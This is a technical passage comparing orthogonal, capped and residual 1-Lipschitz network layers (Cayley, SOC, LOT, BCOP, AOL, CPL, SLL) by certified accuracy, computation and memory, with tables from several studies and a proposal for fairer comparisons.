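Cayley layers start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and compute

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For any vector v, vᵀAv is zero, so (I + A)v and (I − A)v have the same length. Q maps the first to the second, so it preserves length. For a convolution, the method applies this formula to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform.

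Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) also starts from a skew-symmetric operation L, in this case a convolution, and computes its exponential:

x + Lx + L²x/2 + L³x/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always a rotation. In the plane, for example, the matrix with rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0) gives a rotation by the angle θ. The exponential is an infinite series, so implementations have to truncate it. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues) describes an implementation that uses five terms in training and twelve afterwards, with L scaled to a norm of 1. The omitted terms then sum to at most about 0.01 in training and a few billionths afterwards.

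Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) takes an unconstrained matrix V at each frequency and computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), the closest orthogonal matrix, with ten steps of Newton's method.

A block reflector uses the formula

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), the layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁). The matrix to invert is only as wide as V, so a narrow V saves computation.

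### Four constraints in the same network

Li and colleagues compared BCOP with three other ways of limiting a convolution's norm to 1: one-sided spectral normalization, singular value clipping, and orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel before dividing it by the kernel width. They trained each method in the same small and large convolutional networks with the same hinge loss, repeating every combination five times. The table gives average percentages, with certified accuracy measured at a radius of 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 (about 0.14) on CIFAR-10.

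| Data, network and measure | Spectral normalization | Reshaped kernel | Clipping | BCOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, clean | 96.9 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| MNIST, small, certified | 43.0 | 43.6 | 28.9 | 45.8 |
| MNIST, large, clean | 98.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, large, certified | 53.8 | 55.2 | 38.0 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small, clean | 62.2 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small, certified | 48.0 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
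| CIFAR-10, large, clean | 67.5 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large, certified | 53.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 58.7 |

BCOP had the highest clean and certified accuracy in every case, with certified accuracy 1.5 to 3 points above the next best method. For the large CIFAR-10 network, its certified accuracy was 5.1 points higher than with spectral normalization. The standard deviation between runs was at most half a point for both methods, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

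Among the other three methods, a higher average singular value did not guarantee higher certified accuracy. Clipping kept the singular values larger than spectral normalization did, but its certified accuracy was no higher on CIFAR-10 and about 14 to 16 percentage points lower on MNIST. Li and colleagues clipped the weights only once every 100 updates, and these abrupt corrections may have disturbed training.

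The MNIST results are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results because the training target was smaller than the test radius. On MNIST, margins wider than 2.12 did not reduce the hinge loss further, and that margin corresponds to a certified radius of 1.5. The test used a radius of 1.58, so an image that only just met the training target failed the test. On CIFAR-10, the target radius was 0.5, well above the test radius of 0.14.

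### Results from separate papers

Comparisons across papers are less consistent. Leino and colleagues' GloRo (2021) trains against the product bound without capping or orthogonalizing any layer. It certified 58.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, almost the same as BCOP's 58.7, and had a clean accuracy of 77.0 per cent against BCOP's 72.4. On MNIST at 1.58, it certified 62.8 per cent, about six points more than the large BCOP network. GloRo's loss accounts for the radius to be certified, while the hinge loss used for the BCOP result stopped penalizing examples at a smaller radius, so the MNIST gap may come from the loss.

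In 2022, Prach and Lampert's column-rescaled AOL network, trained for a target radius of 1, reached 62.6 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. This was 3.9 points higher than the large BCOP network, even though AOL only caps the spectral norm and does not enforce orthogonality. Its clean accuracy was 70.4 per cent, two points lower than BCOP's. The networks also differed in architecture and loss, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the constraint itself.

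### Seven layers with the same training time

In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared AOL and four of the orthogonal constructions using the same convolutional architecture, MaxMin activation, loss and optimizer. They built networks with each layer type in up to four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million weights, and trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. For each layer type, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the one that gave the most certified validation images.

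The study also included two residual layers that are neither plain caps nor orthogonal. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀReLU(Wx + b),

which is the layer of Murari and colleagues with the largest τ they allow. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) is the residual layer of Araujo and colleagues. The table lists the best certified accuracy at 36/255 over all sizes, in per cent, along with the clean accuracy of the same network on CIFAR-10. Imagenette is a ten-class selection of larger photographs.

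| Layer | Constraint | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | Cap | 73.7 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | Orthogonal | 74.6 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 74.2 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| LOT | Orthogonal | 76.6 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SOC | Orthogonal | 76.9 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | Residual | 76.8 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
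| SLL | Residual | 75.3 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |

AOL and BCOP tied on CIFAR-10 when the rest of the training matched, although their original papers reported results 3.9 points apart. Orthogonality alone does not predict which layer will do well. The orthogonal layers differed by up to 5.2 points on CIFAR-10. SOC certified the most images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LOT on Tiny-ImageNet, and CPL on Imagenette.

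Differences of a percentage point or less are weak evidence that one method is better than another. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 60 per cent, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about half a point. The published table does not include the spread over repeated runs, and picking the best size after testing slightly inflates every method's accuracy.

Prach and colleagues suggest that how a layer passes its input forward affects its performance. SOC, CPL and SLL, which all add something to an unchanged copy of the input, generally did better. AOL and LOT don't do this but start training as the identity, and they did better overall than BCOP and Cayley, which do neither. The explanation fits most of the table, though LOT outperformed SLL on all three datasets where both have results.

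CPL's formula helps explain why a residual layer can work without an orthogonality constraint. Suppose every ReLU unit is active, and consider an input direction that W stretches by a fraction s of its maximum. The layer multiplies changes in this direction by 1 − 2s². This factor is 0.98 at s = 0.1 and −1 at s = 1, so the layer nearly preserves the length of the change in both cases. Only intermediate values of s shrink the change substantially, with a factor of 0.02 at s = 0.7. In a plain capped layer, a singular value of 0.1 reduces a change to a tenth of its length. If W has orthonormal rows and all units are active, the linear part of CPL is a block reflector.

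The study found no sign that vanishing gradients hold back AOL, CPL or SLL, but this conclusion is based on accuracy, not on measurements of the gradients. The study did not test spectral normalization, so its result is consistent with the gradient shrinkage that occurs there. Trained AOL layers are often close to orthogonal, and the residual layers, CPL and SLL, carry a copy of their input forward.

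### Time and memory

An equal time limit gives slower layers fewer passes through the data, but this did not determine the ranking, since SOC and LOT are both slow to train and were among the best. Computational requirements still limit which layers are practical on a given machine.

The next table uses Prach and colleagues' formulas for one convolution with 256 input and output channels, a 3-by-3 kernel, an 8-by-8 grid and a batch of 256 images. The figures include only the leading terms of the forward pass during training. BCOP is missing because its total depends on the number of Björck rounds.

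| Layer | Multiplications, billions | Stored numbers, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| AOL | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| CPL | 19.4 | 13.2 |
| SLL | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| SOC | 48.3 | 21.6 |
| Cayley | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| LOT | 44.0 | 180 |

Operation counts don't reliably predict running time. Cayley needs the fewest multiplications of the layers compared, but its measured time per pass through the data was much longer than an ordinary convolution's, probably because GPUs invert many small matrices less efficiently than they multiply large ones. SOC performs five convolutions but took only about three times as long as an ordinary one. Memory was a more serious limit for LOT, whose largest network did not fit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes.

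After training, BCOP and AOL networks run as fast as ordinary ones, while CPL and SLL networks still need two convolutions per layer. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best overall compromise, SOC when computation is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed matters most.

### Tabular data

In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) compared AOL with orthogonal layers on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, which collects tables of measurements from fields such as physics and biology. Every network had four hidden layers with between 32 and 512 units each. The AOL and orthogonal networks had nearly the same number of weights, at most about 695,000.

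The orthogonal networks had an average clean accuracy of 69.7 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for AOL. At a radius of 1, they certified 19.7 per cent of examples on average, and AOL certified 10.0 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with those for images, because the meaning of a radius of 1 depends on the scale of each table's columns.

The result favours orthogonal layers more clearly than the image experiments do, but the training setup may have put AOL at a disadvantage. Juston and colleagues used cross-entropy without a target margin, and the same initial learning rate and weight decay for all methods. AOL also depends heavily on its starting weights. With Gaussian starting weights at a width of 512, four AOL layers would shrink a typical input to 0.3 per cent of its length.

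The same paper proposes a cap that falls between division and orthogonalization. For any matrix W, it computes

W(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2), with α > 0,

which changes each singular value σ to σ/√(α + σ²). The result is always below 1, so the method needs no estimate of the norm. With α = 1, the singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 become 0.95, 0.71 and 0.20. Dividing by the norm would give 1, 0.33 and 0.07. As α approaches zero, the formula approaches the one LOT uses and every nonzero singular value approaches 1. A Cholesky factorization, which writes a symmetric matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, can replace the matrix square root and takes about an eighth of the computation.

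Juston and colleagues use this cap inside a residual block with several inner layers and bound the block as a whole. Their best version for certification averaged 70.2 per cent clean accuracy and certified 21.7 per cent at a radius of 1, both slightly above the orthogonal networks. Wang and Manchester's sandwich layers did better still at every certified radius, but the largest sandwich network had over twice as many weights as the largest orthogonal one. As with CPL, bounding larger parts of the network together seems to help more than making each matrix orthogonal.

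### The strongest recent networks

Recent networks with high certified accuracy mostly use orthogonal weights. BRONet (2025) builds its layers from block reflectors, and LipNeXt (2026) also keeps its matrices orthogonal.

LipNeXt's reported gains show that orthogonal layers scale well, but they do not measure the benefit of orthogonality. Measuring it would require a comparison with a network of the same size with capped spectral norms, trained with the same optimizer and data. Some recent systems add generated images to their training data, which can improve certified accuracy whichever layer they use.

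### What else changes certified accuracy

The table compares the size of the layer's effect with the effects of other choices. All comparisons are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| AOL to BCOP, with equal training time | 61.5 to 61.5 | 0 |
| Spectral normalization to BCOP, in Li and colleagues' large network | 53.6 to 58.7 | 5.1 |
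| Smallest to medium SOC network | 61.3 to 66.3 | 5.0 |
| Li and colleagues' small to large network, with BCOP | 50.0 to 58.7 | 8.7 |
| Dense to convolutional network, both with orthogonal weights | 50.0 to 58.7 | 8.7 |
| BCOP as trained in 2019 to BCOP as trained in 2024 | 58.7 to 61.5 | 2.8 |
| Target radius of 1/16 to 1, with AOL | 45.3 to 62.6 | 17.3 |

The loss target has the largest effect on certified accuracy. A poorly chosen target can lower a good layer's certified accuracy by more than the largest difference between any two layers in these experiments. Network size and architecture also matter more than the choice between AOL and BCOP, and about as much as the choice between spectral normalization and BCOP.

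When training time is fixed, larger networks improve certified accuracy only up to a point. SOC's accuracy fell from 66.3 per cent at medium size to 65.4 at the largest, and LOT's fell from 64.6 to 58.7 between its second and third sizes. A large network completes fewer passes through the data in 24 hours, so a study with a longer limit might rank the layers differently.

The effect of the activation is clearest in Li and colleagues' estimates of the Wasserstein distance, where higher values are better. On generated CIFAR-10 images, spectral normalization scored 3.07 with ReLU and 3.29 with MaxMin, while BCOP scored 4.39 and 5.34. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the score by 7 per cent with spectral normalization and 22 per cent with BCOP. Replacing spectral normalization with BCOP raised it by 43 per cent with ReLU and 62 per cent with MaxMin. A comparison using only ReLU would therefore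 understate the advantage of orthogonal layers.

The effect of depth is harder to isolate. Prach and colleagues varied the size of their models by changing width, not depth. Juston and colleagues write that adding layers did not change their rankings, but their main results all use four hidden layers. The shrinkage from a plain capped layer compounds with depth, so a comparison of shallow networks could miss most of its effect.

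### The case for capped layers

With a cap on the spectral norm, a network can discard directions it doesn't need. Orthogonal layers of equal input and output width must preserve every direction, including noise, until a later layer narrows. Delattre and colleagues found that penalizing norms above 1 did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but they did not report certified accuracy for that network. In Li and colleagues' direct comparison, the extra freedom of the capped layers brought no benefit.

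Orthogonal convolutions also restrict the architecture. An orthogonal layer preserves length, so an input with one nonzero pixel must produce an output of the same length whether that pixel is in a corner or in the middle. With zero padding, part of the corner pixel's output would fall outside the image, so the weights that produce that part must be zero. Applying this to all four corners leaves a kernel with a single nonzero position, which cannot detect patterns across pixels. Li and colleagues therefore used circular padding and replaced strides and pooling with a step that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels. Capped layers work with ordinary padding and strides.

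A firmer advantage of capped layers, at least in small networks, is that they take less computation to train. AOL needs no Fourier transform or repeated convolution. In the 2024 study, it matched or came close to BCOP and Cayley on three of the four image datasets and beat both on Tiny-ImageNet. A team with a small budget may be able to use AOL to certify nearly as many images with much less computation.

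Capped layers might also suffice when the required radius is small, since a small radius needs less slope, but the evidence for this is limited. In the tabular experiments, the gap between AOL and orthogonal layers grew from 6.7 points in clean accuracy to 9.7 points at a radius of 1. But on CIFAR-10, AOL with a target radius of 1 certified 47.9 per cent at a radius of 0.42, so a capped network trained with a suitable loss can also be useful at larger radii. Spectral normalization trailed BCOP by 5.1 points even at a radius of 0.14, so not all caps are equally suitable at small radii.

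### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test would change only the layer and keep the same architecture, padding, activation, augmentation and training images, including any generated ones. If an orthogonal layer cannot use zero padding or strides, the capped network should follow the same restrictions in the main comparison. A second comparison could then let each method use its preferred architecture, to measure how much the restrictions reduce certified accuracy.

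Using the same settings for every method is not always fair, however. A learning rate that suits an orthogonal layer can be wrong for a spectrally normalized one, whose gradients may be much smaller. The same is true of the loss target and the starting weights. Each method should therefore get the same number of trials to tune these settings on held-out images. The 2024 study tuned the learning rate and weight decay this way, but it used the same loss for every layer, with a target radius of about 0.28.

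Comparisons also need a common limit on training time and memory. Training every layer for the same number of passes over the data would favour slow layers, although a limit in hours can favour fast ones. Prach and colleagues therefore trained for 2, 10 and 24 hours to show whether a slower layer eventually overtakes a faster one.

SOC truncates a series, LOT stops after ten steps, and CPL and spectral normalization usually rely on power iteration, so a spectral norm of exactly 1 is an assumption in each case. Certificates for all the methods should instead use the same independent calculation of a proven upper bound on each trained layer's norm, which removes this difference between them.

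The test should also report certified accuracy over a range of radii, since the ranking at 0.14 may not hold at 1. Several training runs per method would show how much the results vary by chance. Because both networks are tested on the same images, counting the images that only one network certifies gives a more sensitive comparison than the two certified accuracies alone.

Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy, as Brau and colleagues note. Li and colleagues' large BCOP network certified 58.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images but classified 64.4 per cent correctly under a multi-step attack of the same size. Attacking the same images would therefore help to explain a gap in certified accuracy between two layers. If both did equally well under strong attacks, a tighter certificate would be a likelier explanation for the gap than greater resistance to attack.

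The most useful missing experiment would test spectral normalization and singular value clipping in a current training setup. Li and colleagues compared both with an orthogonal layer, but only in 2019 and with one hinge target per dataset. The 2024 study used larger networks and tuned each method more carefully, but the only method it included that caps the norm without enforcing orthogonality was AOL, whose trained layers are nearly orthogonal. The new experiment would replace only the layers of a strong orthogonal network with accurately capped ones, then train from random weights and again from the orthogonal network's initial weights. This would show how much of the orthogonal network's advantage comes from the constraint and how much from the initial weights.
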